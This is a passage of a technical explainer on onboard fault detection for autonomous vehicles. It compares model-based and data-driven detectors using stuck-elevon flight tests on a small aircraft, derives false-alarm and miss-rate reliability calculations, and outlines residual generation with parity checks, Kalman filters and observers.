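# Data-driven and model-based fault detection on board autonomous vehicles: how their reliability compares

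## What an onboard fault detector does

An onboard fault detector is software that checks whether a vehicle's parts still work while the vehicle is operating. It uses signals the vehicle already produces: the autopilot's commands to motors and control surfaces, and the readings from gyroscopes, airspeed probes and other sensors. When it detects a fault, it reports that a part has broken, and often which part. An autonomous vehicle has no driver or pilot on board to feel a car pull to one side or an aircraft shudder and work out the cause. If a fault is detected late, a small aircraft may be impossible to save.

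Engineers in this field distinguish between faults, anomalies and failures. A fault is an unpermitted change in a component, such as a sensor starting to read too high. An anomaly is a departure from expected behaviour, and a failure is the loss of a function the vehicle needs. Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), in *UAV-SEAD*, a paper that introduces a collection of drone flight logs, point out that a fault can exist for some time without causing a failure if the control system compensates for it. Anomalies can also have causes other than faults, such as a gust of wind. Because the detector can observe only anomalies, it always has to infer whether a fault is present.

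### One fault from start to response

The Vireo is a small electric aircraft at the University of Minnesota. It weighs 1.28 kg, spans just under a metre and has no tail. It steers using only two hinged surfaces on the wing, called elevons because they combine the jobs of elevator and aileron. When the elevons move together, the nose pitches up or down, and when they move in opposite directions, the aircraft rolls. A servomotor drives each elevon, and three servomotors broke in 35 flights. Venkataraman, Bauer and colleagues chose a stuck elevon as the test fault in *Comparison of Fault Detection and Isolation Methods for a Small Unmanned Aircraft* because the servomotors were unreliable and sticking is the riskiest way for one to fail.

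Suppose the right elevon sticks with its trailing edge 5° up. The autopilot keeps sending it commands, and because the Vireo has no sensor on its control surfaces, the autopilot gets no signal that the elevon has stopped moving. But the aircraft's motion changes. Roll depends on half the difference between the two elevon angles, and pitch on half their sum. If the autopilot commands both elevons to 0°, the aircraft responds as it would to a command for 2.5° of right roll and 2.5° of nose-up pitch. The gyroscope measures the roll.

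The simplest of the detectors that Venkataraman and colleagues built works on this roll rate. It takes the autopilot's roll command and passes it through equations for the servo, which include a delay of 0.05 seconds, and then through equations for the aircraft. The result is the roll rate that a healthy Vireo would show. Subtracting the measured rate gives the residual:

*e* = *p̂* − *p*

Here *p̂* is the predicted roll rate and *p* the measured one. A filter smooths the residual, and the detector declares a fault when the size of the smoothed residual reaches a threshold of 12.5° per second. Venkataraman and colleagues set the threshold so that the residual never crossed it in recordings of healthy flights. A lower threshold would catch faults sooner, but noise and small errors in the equations would cause more false alarms.

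To test this, they froze the right elevon eleven times over two flights, at 5° to 7°, and ran the detector on the recordings afterwards. It detected ten of the eleven faults, taking between 2.2 and 12.9 seconds. Much of that variation has little to do with the size of the fault. On one flight, the same 5° fault took 2.5 seconds to detect one time and 12.9 seconds another. The aircraft was flying a rectangular circuit, and detection took longer on the straight sides than in the banked turns at the corners. This is probably because a turn requires large elevon movements, so a stuck elevon soon produces the wrong motion, whereas in straight flight it may be fairly close to where the autopilot would have put it.

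### Detection, isolation and estimation

The response to a fault depends on how much is known about the fault. Detection shows only that a fault exists. The roll-rate residual can do this, but it cannot show which elevon is stuck, because a right elevon stuck up and a left elevon stuck down both roll the aircraft to the right. Venkataraman and colleagues suggest using the residual to release a parachute, since detection alone is enough for that.

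Isolation means finding the faulty component. The second detector calculates each elevon's position twice, once from the command and once from the aircraft's motion, and the difference between the two is that elevon's residual. It correctly identified the right-hand elevon as faulty in all ten of the faults it detected. In two of those, the left residual also crossed its threshold, but later than the right one, so the order of crossing showed which elevon was faulty.

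Estimation means determining the size of the fault. Kabaoglu and Sariel call this step identification, which other writers use to mean isolation. The third detector runs three models in parallel, one healthy, one with the left elevon stuck and one with the right elevon stuck, and selects the one that best fits the measurements. The stuck-elevon models also estimate the angle at which the surface has jammed. This estimate was off by 0.2° to 2.8° for the faults of 5° to 6°, and by up to 5.2° for the two brief 7° faults. An error that large could matter to a controller that relies on the estimate.

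| Detector | Faults declared | Time to declare | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-rate residual | 10 of 11 | 2.2–12.9 s | A fault exists |
| One residual per elevon | 10 of 11 | 1.3–8.3 s | Which elevon |
| Three models side by side | 11 of 11 | 2.7–14.7 s | Which elevon, and roughly where it stuck |

Eleven faults in the same elevon of one aircraft give only weak evidence for ranking the three, but they show why the choice of detector should take the intended response into account. If a pilot will take over by remote control, a quick and correct warning may be enough. If the autopilot will switch to a control law that flies the aircraft on the remaining elevon, the detector must correctly identify which side is faulty, and some control laws also require the faulty elevon's angle.

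### The kinds of fault

Components go wrong in a few typical ways, and the same terms describe faults in sensors and in the servos and surfaces that steer the vehicle. Freeman (2014) defines most of these terms in the doctoral thesis *Reliability Assessment for Low-cost Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*.

| Fault | What the component does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Keeps a constant, or nearly constant, offset from the correct value | A servo gear slips and the aileron sits 5° from its commanded angle |
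| Ramp | Moves steadily further from the correct value | A sensor reading drifts over several minutes |
| Stuck | Stays at one value whatever the command or the true state | A broken linkage holds an elevon in place |
| Hard-over | Sticks at one end of its travel | A rudder jams at full deflection |
| Oscillatory | Swings back and forth without a command to do so | A faulty electronic part makes an aileron shake |
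| Intermittent | Goes wrong, recovers, and goes wrong again | A loose connector cuts out under vibration |

The shape of a fault affects how easily a detector can find it. Freeman found that a ramp, which grows from zero, is harder to detect than a sudden bias, which changes the vehicle's motion at once. Hard-over faults are easy to detect but leave little room for recovery. The Vireo's elevons travel from 30° up to 20° down, but the aircraft can hold steady level flight only if a stuck elevon is between 7° up and 5° down. Intermittent faults are difficult for any detector that declares a fault only after a residual has stayed high for some time, because each recovery restarts the wait.

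In *From theory to flight tests*, the Airbus engineers Goupil, Dayre and Brot explain that oscillatory faults matter most on large aircraft, where a shaking control surface puts extra load on the structure. *Oscillatory failure detection in the flight control system of a civil aircraft* distinguishes a "liquid" failure, in which a false signal adds to the proper control signal, from a "solid" one, in which the false signal replaces it and the surface no longer follows its commands at all.

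### Duplicate hardware and calculated checks

Airliner manufacturers mostly detect faults by installing redundant hardware and comparing the copies. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), reporting on a workshop of industrial and academic specialists, describes this as standard practice for guidance and control, and adds that the spare hardware also keeps enough control available after a fault. The Boeing 777 carries three of each flight computer, electrical system, hydraulic system and communication channel. Comparing copies doesn't require a model of how the aircraft flies. If two sensors disagree, one is wrong, and a third can outvote it.

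Voting assumes that most of the copies are healthy. Goupil and colleagues describe a case, based on recorded flight data, in which two of three airspeed readings drift away from the true speed together and a majority vote would have chosen a false speed. They added two "virtual sensors", airspeeds calculated from other measurements. Both stayed close to the third, healthy reading, and the software selected that reading after a brief disturbance.

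A sensor's own electrical checks cannot replace comparison. They catch a broken wire but miss a bent vane or a bad calibration, which makes the reading wrong without breaking the circuit. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reports that false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX activated MCAS, a flight-control function that pushed the nose down. The sensor measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. The revised software compares readings from the aircraft's two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time.

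Small vehicles can rarely carry three of everything, as the 777 does. Every extra servo, sensor or computer costs money, and on a small drone the added weight and power use reduce payload or flying time. Some duplication is possible. For example, a student team at Minnesota split the elevator of a larger model aircraft into two halves with a servo each, so that one broken servo would leave some control of pitch.

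The alternative is analytical redundancy, which checks a component against a calculated value instead of a second component. The Vireo's predicted roll rate and the virtual airspeed sensors are examples. Airliners also use it, which saves weight. The Airbus A380 has a certified detector of this kind for oscillatory faults, and an improved version on the A350 can find oscillations half as large. Catching small oscillations sooner lets designers build less extra strength into the structure.

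### Two ways to describe a healthy vehicle

For a calculated check, a model-based detector gets the expected value from equations that describe how fast a servo moves, how strongly an elevon rolls the aircraft, and how quickly the roll dies away. Engineers derive the equations from physics and measure the constants in experiments. The detector enters the actual commands, and often the measurements, into these equations and looks for residuals that stay well away from zero.

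A data-driven detector uses recordings to define expected behaviour. Freeman built one for another small Minnesota aircraft, using flights in which the healthy aircraft repeated a set roll manoeuvre. At each moment, the detector takes the gap between commanded and measured roll angle over the past second, breaks it into five frequencies, and compares the result with the average and spread in the healthy flights. The less probable the result, the higher the anomaly score, and a score above 1 counts as a warning. The detector uses no equations of flight. Other data-driven detectors use trained machine-learning models, and some of them learn from examples of faults as well as from healthy operation. Data-driven and model-based methods have also been applied to the same problems. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016)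 applies a data-driven method to the oscillatory faults that Airbus had already addressed with equations.

Data-driven and model-based detectors both depend on a description of how the healthy vehicle behaves, and both make mistakes when that description is wrong. Freeman remarks that training data plays much the same role in a data-driven detector as the model does in a model-based one. When he ran his data-driven detector on simulated flights with slightly altered aircraft dynamics, its score was sometimes high before he had introduced any fault. He designed his model-based detector for airspeeds of 16 to 20 metres per second and expected its diagnoses to get worse outside that range.

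Writing good equations for a model-based detector takes skilled and expensive work, but an engineer can then use them to calculate the effect of a fault that has never occurred. A data-driven detector requires less theory but a great deal of flying to collect recordings. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that hundreds of flights may go by before one anomaly occurs naturally, and that deliberately causing one can end in a crash.

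### How a controller can hide a fault

Most autonomous vehicles use feedback control. The controller measures the gap between what it commanded and what happened, and adjusts its commands to close the gap, whatever the cause. If an aileron develops a bias and the aircraft starts to roll, the controller commands the opposite roll until the wings are level again, so the flight path looks normal even though the fault is still there.

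Freeman recorded this. After a sudden aileron bias, his anomaly score rose sharply, then fell back about ten seconds later although the aileron was still out of place. The model-based detector kept tracking the bias to the end of the flight. This difference may not be due only to the use of equations rather than data, because the two detectors also had different inputs. The anomaly score used only the error in roll angle, which the controller works to remove. The model-based detector also received the aileron command, and an aircraft that needs constant aileron to fly level does not match the equations for a healthy one. A data-driven detector that also received the command might well have kept detecting the fault for longer.

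Even while the vehicle flies well, masking a bias uses aileron travel that would otherwise be available for a turn or a gust, so the first visible sign of trouble may come when the controller runs out of travel. Masking also links the detector's design to the controller's. Venkataraman and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, when the model is imperfect, the best design for one depends on the design of the other. They still took the Vireo's controller as given, as an engineer adding a detector to an existing vehicle usually must. Freeman deliberately tested with the autopilot engaged because much of the research in the field leaves out the controller and so misses its effect on detection.

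## Setting the required detection time and error rates

A detector's requirements follow from the accident it is meant to prevent, such as loss of control of a Vireo aircraft with a stuck elevon. The probability of losing control depends on how long the detector takes to declare a fault, how often it misses one, and how often it declares one in a healthy aircraft. Because the detection threshold affects all three, an engineer has to set their limits together.

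### How long the vehicle can wait

The allowable delay ends when the vehicle leaves the region from which it can still recover. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) exactly defines such a region using a time limit for recovery and the trim set, the conditions in which the aircraft can fly steadily indefinitely. The region contains every state from which some permitted use of the controls brings the aircraft back to the trim set within the time limit. A stuck control surface shrinks the region by ruling out some control movements, so the region has to be calculated for the damaged vehicle.

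Calculating that region for a real aircraft is difficult, so Venkataraman and colleagues used a simpler substitute. They took three limits from work by Wilborn and Foster on loss of control in airliners, and simulated how soon a Vireo with a stuck elevon would cross one of them. One limit keeps the bank angle within 45° and the nose between 10° below the horizon and 25° above it. The other two compare the position of the working elevon with the current pitch or roll plus the change expected over the next second. An aircraft that is still upright can therefore cross them if it is rolling fast or running out of control travel.

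The simulations covered level flight, steady turns and entries into turns, all with the ordinary controller engaged. For faults within 1° of the elevon's normal position in level flight, the worst case was a 20° banked turn, which left 9 seconds. That time has to cover detection, isolation and the switch to a new control law, and larger faults leave less of it.

A fault declared after the 9-second limit counts as a missed detection, because the aircraft may already be lost. Applying this limit to the eleven flight-test faults changes how the three Vireo detectors compare. The detector with three models side by side declared every fault, but three took it 12.0, 13.5 and 14.7 seconds, so it declared only eight in time. The roll-rate detector declared nine in time, and the detector with one residual per elevon declared ten. The 9 seconds are uncertain because they come from a simulation and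 from limits written for airliners, and a small unmanned aircraft can probably tolerate more violent motion.

If the fault makes the vehicle unstable, there is a shorter calculation. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) finds the longest permissible delay by solving for the moment when the faulty vehicle's state reaches a fixed bound, such as a maximum speed or, for an underwater vehicle, a maximum depth. In the simplest case, a single deviation grows exponentially from *x*₀ at a rate *a* and reaches the limit *x*ₘₐₓ after a time

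Δ = ln(*x*ₘₐₓ / *x*₀) / *a*

A bank error of 2° that grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per second reaches a 45° limit after 6.2 seconds. Doubling the limit to 90° adds only 1.4 seconds, so relaxing the limit gives a slow detector little extra time.

On an airliner, an oscillating control surface may threaten the structure long before the pilots lose control, so designers state the detection time limit in cycles. Xue's *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System* lists requirements for a civil aircraft. The detector must catch an oscillation of more than 2° at 0.2 to 1 Hz within two cycles, which is 10 seconds at 0.2 Hz and 2 seconds at 1 Hz. It must catch an oscillation of more than 10° at 1 to 2 Hz within one cycle, which is at most 1 second.

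Whoever designs the vehicle's response to a fault also needs to know how long detection takes. In the simulations of *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter* (2025), a drone that lost a rotor took 1.3 seconds on average to detect the failure, then headed for the nearest safe landing zone. It recovered in eight of ten runs. *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2024) includes no detector but assumes that one would find and isolate a jammed actuator within 0.1 seconds. The fastest detection in the Vireo flights took 1.26 seconds. Aircraft differ, but anyone who pairs a controller with a slower detector than its designer assumed needs to test the two together.

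### What a false alarm costs

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Switching to a healthy backup disrupts the flight little at first, but leaves the vehicle without a spare. The drone in *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) makes an emergency landing after any actuator fault in flight and its mission fails, so each false alarm would also end a mission. Deploying a parachute ends the flight too, and the wind determines where the aircraft lands.

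Flying on with one elevon is less drastic. In *Fault Detection and Basic In-Flight Reconfiguration of a Small UAV*, Bauer, Venkataraman and colleagues set the Vireo's working elevon to the same angle as the stuck one, double the roll controller's gains to make up for the lost surface, and use the throttle to keep both airspeed and altitude within acceptable limits. After a false alarm, the aircraft would fly with this looser control even though both elevons work.

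Because faults are rare, even a detector with few false alarms can be wrong most of the time when it declares a fault. Take a component that fails once in 1,000 hours and a detector that catches every failure but gives one false alarm per 100 hours. Over 1,000 hours there will be about one true alarm and ten false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. In general, the fraction of alarms that are true is

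*λ*·*D* / (*λ*·*D* + *r*)

where *λ* is the fault rate, *D* the probability of detecting a fault and *r* the false-alarm rate. For nine alarms in ten to be true, the detector in this example could give only one false alarm in 9,000 hours. If the component failed every 50 hours instead, two alarms in three would be true with no change to the detector.

When only one alarm in eleven is true, releasing a parachute makes sense only if the loss it would prevent is more than ten times the harm a false release would cause. That may well be the case over a crowd, but probably isn't over an empty field. A designer can also set two thresholds, a lower one for alerting a remote pilot and a higher one for releasing the parachute.

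### From errors per sample to errors per hour

Researchers usually quote a detector's error probabilities per sample, that is, for each time the software checks the residual. Safety requirements are normally per hour. If *P* is the probability of a false alarm in one sample and the samples are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *N* samples is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*N*

Here 1 − *P* is the chance that one sample raises no alarm, and raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that none of the *N* samples does. The expected number of alarms is *N* times *P*. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* uses the formula in reverse to convert the probability of a fault over a long period into a probability for each time step of a simulation.

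Bauer and colleagues ran their fault estimators at 50 Hz, which gives 180,000 samples an hour. If the healthy residual follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation *σ*, 0.27% of healthy samples exceed a threshold of 3*σ*. That produces about 486 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 5.8*σ*.

A higher threshold slows detection, especially of small faults. The table gives the average time to detect a fault that shifts the residual by two or four sigma, again assuming independent samples at 50 Hz.

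| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect a 2*σ* shift | Average time to detect a 4*σ* shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*σ* | 486 an hour | 0.13 s | 0.02 s |
| 4*σ* | 11 an hour | 0.9 s | 0.04 s |
| 5*σ* | 1 in 10 hours | 15 s | 0.13 s |
| 5.83*σ* | 1 in 1,000 hours | 5.2 minutes | 0.6 s |

With the highest of these thresholds and the Vireo's 9-second limit, the detector would miss about 97% of the two-sigma faults and almost none of the four-sigma ones. A requirement therefore has to state the smallest fault the detector must catch. The false-alarm figures are too low, because residuals recorded in flight tend to have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

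Requiring a high reading to persist can reduce false alarms without such a high threshold. *Analysis of LTV Fault Detection Schemes with Additive Faults*, by Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, describes the up-down counter, a common device in avionics. The count rises with every sample above the threshold and falls with every sample below it, and the detector declares a fault when the count passes a set value. A simpler rule is to wait for three samples in a row above three sigma. If samples were independent, this would cut false alarms from 486 an hour to about one every 280 hours, while delaying detection by 0.04 seconds.

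Real detectors rarely do so well, because neighbouring samples are usually correlated. A gust lasts for many samples, and the filters that smooth a residual carry part of each value over into the next. The formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N* is valid only if the samples are independent. In an extreme case, a residual that changes only once a second has 3,600 independent values an hour instead of 180,000. It still spends 0.27% of its time above three sigma, but in about ten excursions an hour, each at least 50 samples long, so waiting for three samples in a row would not remove any of them.

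The formula overestimates the rate of false alarms but can dangerously underestimate the rate of missed detections. If a fault has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold in each sample, the formula puts the chance of missing it in 20 independent samples at about one in a million. If the residual hardly changes over those 20 samples, the chance is close to one in two. The usual remedy is to simulate the correlated residual many times and count the errors, but acceptable error rates are so low that errors take a very long time to appear in a simulation.

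### Duplicated and calculated altitude

Comparing a duplicate sensor with a calculated check requires the same care. *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* (Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues, 2011) gives the error probabilities of two systems that monitor an aircraft's altitude in a gentle climb. One has two identical pressure sensors, and its residual is the difference between their altitude readings. The other has a single pressure sensor and calculates a second altitude from airspeed and flight-path angle by adding up the climb over time. Small errors build up in that sum, so a filter gradually removes any lasting difference from the residual. Both systems declare a fault when the residual exceeds 9 metres.

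| Per sample, at 20 Hz | Two pressure sensors | Calculated altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.9995 | 0.9977 |
| Probability of a false alarm | 0.0271 | 0.0196 |

The calculated check gives fewer false alarms but misses a faulty sample more than four times as often. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because the two residuals have different amounts of noise. A fair comparison would require adjusting each threshold until the false-alarm rates matched. Wheeler and colleagues also offer little justification for their numerical values, since their aim was to demonstrate the method of analysis. Still, the results show that a calculated check can perform almost as well as a duplicate sensor when the equations are right.

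Neither system would be usable as it stands. At 20 Hz there are 72,000 samples an hour, and with no fault present the two pressure sensors would differ by more than 9 metres in about 1,950 of them. The corresponding figure for the calculated altitude is about 1,410 samples, but the filter correlates them, so the number of separate alarms can't be worked out from the per-sample probability alone.

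The filter also affects detection. In their related study of an airspeed and altitude probe, Wheeler and colleagues found that a fault in the static pressure reading makes the residual jump, shrink and then change sign. The fault is hard to detect from about two to seven minutes after it begins, even though the reading is wrong throughout. A requirement to declare the fault within a minute would account for this, but an average detection probability might not.

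### Two actuators and one detector

An engineer must combine a detector's errors with the failure rates of the hardware to find out how good the detector has to be. *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems* (Hu and Seiler, 2015) does this for a simplified version of an arrangement on the Airbus A380. Two actuators can move one control surface. A detector monitors the primary actuator, and when it declares a fault, the system switches to the backup and stays there. The system fails if a broken actuator controls the surface for 20 samples in a row (0.2 seconds at 100 Hz).

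Such a system can fail within an hour by four routes:

- Missed detection: the primary fails and the detector does not switch to the backup in time.
- False alarm: the primary stays healthy, but a false alarm brings in the backup, and the backup fails.
- Correct detection: the primary fails and the system switches in time, but the backup fails too.
- Early false alarm: a false alarm brings in the backup before the primary fails, and the backup fails as well.

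Let *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ be the probabilities that the primary and the backup fail within the hour, and assume that they fail independently. The missed-detection route then has a probability of about *λ*₁·P(miss), and the false-alarm route about P(false alarm)·*λ*₂. The correct-detection and early-false-alarm routes both need two broken actuators. Together they cover every hour in which both actuators fail, apart from the few already counted as missed detections, so their combined probability is about *λ*₁·*λ*₂. Adding these up gives

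P(system failure) ≈ *λ*₁·P(miss) + P(false alarm)·*λ*₂ + *λ*₁·*λ*₂

This leaves out products of three small probabilities. Hu and Seiler give a similar approximation for two sensors in an earlier conference paper with the same title. Their approximation requires a constant hardware failure rate, detector decisions that are independent from sample to sample, and hourly probabilities of a hardware failure and a false alarm that are both far below one.

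If each actuator fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and the detector has a 1% chance of missing a fault and a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour, the approximation gives a system failure rate of 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is almost fifty times lower than a single actuator's failure rate. Even a perfect detector would leave a rate of 10⁻⁶, the chance that both actuators break. Airliner requirements are far stricter than that, so better detection software alone could not meet them.

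The exact calculation differs mainly in the missed-detection term. If *q* is the probability that the primary fails in any one sample, *P*_D and *P*_F are the per-sample probabilities of detection and false alarm, and *N*₀ is the 20 samples allowed for detection, that term is

*q*(1 − *P*_D)^*N*₀ · [1 − (1 − *P*_F)^*N* (1 − *q*)^*N*] / [1 − (1 − *P*_F)(1 − *q*)]

The fraction is the sum, over every sample in the hour, of the probability that the primary has not yet failed or been switched off by a false alarm. In the 1% example, the exact total is 2.09 × 10⁻⁵, so the approximation is very close.

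Hu and Seiler also work through a much harder case, in which a fault shifts the residual by only 3.5 sigma. With the best threshold, about five sigma, the detector has a 16% chance of a false alarm each hour and misses 27% of faults. The system's probability of failure per hour is 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ by the approximation and 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ by the exact expression. The approximation is slightly too high because it counts some harmless failures. In about 8% of the hours in which the primary actuator breaks, an earlier false alarm has already taken it out of use. Even with the added hardware and software, the system in this case fails a little less than half as often as a single actuator.

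The detector does so badly because a false alarm can occur in any of 360,000 samples an hour, while a fault must be caught within 20 samples. Hu and Seiler found that for shifts of two sigma or less, even the best threshold leaves the system about as unreliable as a single actuator. A badly chosen threshold can make it less reliable than a single actuator. This happens when the chance of a false alarm in an hour exceeds the chance of detecting a fault in time, because the system is then more likely to abandon a good actuator than a broken one. For shifts of ten sigma, the best threshold brings the failure rate down to nearly 10⁻⁶.

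An engineer can also use the approximation in reverse to set a requirement. Three actuators with majority voting, each failing at 10⁻³ per hour, give a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Two actuators with a detector can match that only if the miss probability and the hourly false-alarm probability add up to no more than 0.2%, for instance 0.1% each.

The assumption that failures are independent matters a great deal. If one failure in a hundred disabled both actuators at once, for example through a shared power supply, the chance of losing both would be about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the figure for independent failures. Hu and Seiler can include such correlations in their equations, but they consider the joint failure probabilities impractical to estimate in most cases. The A380 reduces the risk of joint failure on some surfaces by pairing two different types of actuator.

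The approximation does not depend on whether the detector uses equations or recorded data. However, Hu and Seiler calculate the miss and false-alarm probabilities only for a model-based detector with a perfect model of the actuator and Gaussian noise. When no trustworthy calculation exists, the engineer has to estimate both probabilities from tests.

### How much testing a requirement takes

A test without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a detector misses each fault with probability *p*, it will catch *n* independent faults in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

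*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

and this is the upper limit on the miss probability at 95% confidence. Ten faults without a miss show only that the probability is below 26%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 faults, and below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The Vireo's three-model detector declared all eleven test faults, which puts the upper bound on its miss probability at about 24% if late declarations count. With the 9-second limit, it missed three of the eleven, and the upper bound rises to about 56%. The Minnesota team tested eleven faults in two flights, and at that rate 299 faults would take about 55 flights.

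Testing the false-alarm rate requires many hours of fault-free operation. If false alarms occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ* therefore takes about 3/*λ* hours without a false alarm. For a limit of one per 1,000 hours, that is 3,000 hours, or 125 days of continuous flight. If one false alarm occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4,700 hours. The same calculation applies to hardware failures.

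Both rules hold only if the test resembles the intended use and each fault or hour adds new evidence. Repeating one fault 299 times in calm air shows little about other faults or windy conditions. The engineer also can't count recordings used to set the threshold, such as those of the Vireo's healthy flights.

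## Designing a detector from a model of the vehicle

Designing a model-based detector takes five steps: obtain a model, generate a residual, filter it, set a threshold and find a way to isolate the faulty component. The methods for generating the residual differ mainly in what the engineer has to know in advance about noise, disturbances and faults, and in how much the engineer can learn about the fault from the residual.

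### Obtaining the model

*Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Using One Aerodynamic Control Surface* (Venkataraman, 2018) models the Vireo by first estimating the aerodynamic forces from the aircraft's shape and then correcting the equations with flight tests. In those tests the control surfaces moved in chirps, oscillations that sweep from low to high frequency, to measure how the aircraft responds at each frequency. Bench tests measured the speed of the servos. The flights did not measure the phugoid, a slow exchange of height and speed, and this gap later caused errors in one of the detectors.

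The full equations of motion are nonlinear, so engineers usually linearise them around steady flight. The result is accurate only near that flight condition. With terms for disturbances and faults, it has the form

*ẋ* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Ed* + *Ff*

*y* = *Cx* + *Gf* + *n*

The state *x* lists the quantities that describe the motion, and *ẋ* is its rate of change. For the Vireo's sideways motion, the state consists of sideways speed, roll rate, yaw rate and roll angle. The commands are *u*, the measurements are *y* and the sensor noise is *n*. *A*, *B* and *C* contain the model's constants. Disturbances *d*, such as gusts, push the state in the directions given by *E*. Faults *f* enter through *F* if they are in an actuator and through *G* if they are in a sensor.

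For an elevon stuck at one angle, *f* is the difference between that angle and the angle the autopilot commands. It changes whenever the command changes, and it is zero when the two angles are equal.

At 15.4 metres per second, the Vireo's roll equation is

*ṗ* = −3.99*v* − 11.3*p* + 2.5*r* − 201*δ*

where *v* is the sideways speed, *p* the roll rate, *r* the yaw rate and *δ* the aileron angle, which is half the difference between the two elevons. If *v* and *r* stay at zero, an aileron error of 1° changes the roll rate by 17.8° per second (201 divided by 11.3), and about 90% of that change builds up in 0.2 seconds. A sideways gust of 1 metre per second produces the same initial roll acceleration as an aileron error of 1.1°, so a light gust can look like a small fault.

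Some sensor faults can be found without an aerodynamic model. In *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser check an airspeed probe with kinematic equations, which calculate changes in speed and attitude from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The accelerometers already measure the effect of the aerodynamic forces, so the equations need no constants specific to one aircraft and hold throughout the aircraft's range of flight conditions. They can't reveal a stuck elevon because they don't include control-surface angles.

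### Parity checks

A parity check tests whether the measurements and commands satisfy an equation that holds for a healthy vehicle. The Vireo logs data about 92 times a second. At that rate, the roll equation without its sideways-speed and yaw terms gives the residual

*e*(*k*) = *p*(*k*+1) − 0.884*p*(*k*) + 2.06*δ*(*k*)

where *k* counts samples and *δ* is the commanded aileron angle. The residual stays near zero while the aircraft is healthy and the air is calm. If the aileron sits 1° from its command, the residual shifts by about 2° per second.

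Some states have no sensor, such as the Vireo's sideways speed. The engineer can still build a parity check by collecting several successive measurements in a vector *Y* and the matching commands in *U*. Without faults, disturbances or noise, these satisfy

*Y* = *Ox*₀ + *TU*

where *x*₀ is the unknown state at the start of the window, and *O* and *T* follow from *A*, *B* and *C*. The engineer then chooses a matrix *W* for which *WO* = 0 and uses *W*(*Y* − *TU*) as the residual. The unknown state drops out. A suitable *W* always exists if the window contains more measured values than the vehicle has states.

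A parity check requires only the model and can respond within a few samples. However, a basic check does not distinguish faults from gusts, and with a short window most of the sensor noise passes into the residual. Venkataraman and colleagues class the Vireo's roll-rate detector as a parity method. The detector runs the model's equations forward from the commands alone, then heavily smooths the residual.

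### Observers and Kalman-filter innovations

An observer also runs the equations forward, but it uses the measurements to correct its estimate of the state, *x̂*:

d*x̂*/d*t* = *Ax̂* + *Bu* + *L*(*y* − *Cx̂*)

The residual is *y* − *Cx̂*, and the gain *L* sets how strongly the residual corrects the state estimate. A strong correction quickly removes errors left by a poor starting estimate or a passing gust, but it also pulls the estimate towards the motion of the faulty vehicle, so the residual may shrink while the fault is still there.

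A Kalman filter calculates the gain from the expected size of the random disturbances and the sensor noise, which the engineer supplies as covariance matrices. Engineers call its residual, taken just before each correction, the innovation. The filter also predicts the covariance *S* of the innovation *γ* in a healthy vehicle, so one number can test all the measurements together:

*q* = *γ*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*γ*

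The matrix *S*⁻¹ gives noisy measurements less weight and accounts for correlation between measurements. If the model and covariances are right and the noise is Gaussian, *q* follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measurements, so the engineer can calculate the threshold. With two measurements, the probability that *q* exceeds a threshold *h* in a healthy vehicle is e^(−*h*/2). At 92 samples a second, limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a threshold of about 39. The calculation is valid because the innovations of a correct Kalman filter are independent from one sample to the next.

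Summing *q* over a window makes small, lasting faults easier to detect. With two measurements, *q* has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A fault that shifts one innovation by one standard deviation raises the average only to 3, which is hard to notice in a single sample. Over 50 samples, the sum averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and the fault adds 50 to it. The window takes about half a second to fill.

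Engineers often tune the covariances by trial and error, which makes the calculated false-alarm rate unreliable. Venkataraman and colleagues tuned them this way for the Vireo. In their simulations, the innovations usually became small once the filter had settled, so they withheld the measured roll rate from the filter and compared it with the filter's prediction. This kept the comparison sensitive to a fault, but they had no covariance for this residual and so could not apply the chi-square test.

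### Reducing the effect of disturbances

An unknown-input observer removes selected disturbances from the residual, however large they are. The engineer needs to know only the directions in which they act, which are the columns of *E*. The observer calculates its estimate as *x̂* = *z* + *Hy*, where *z* is an internal variable driven by the commands and measurements. In the equation for the estimation error, the disturbance is multiplied by (*I* − *HC*)*E*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Its effect disappears if *HCE* = *E*, and a matrix *H* with this property exists only if

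rank(*CE*) = rank(*E*)

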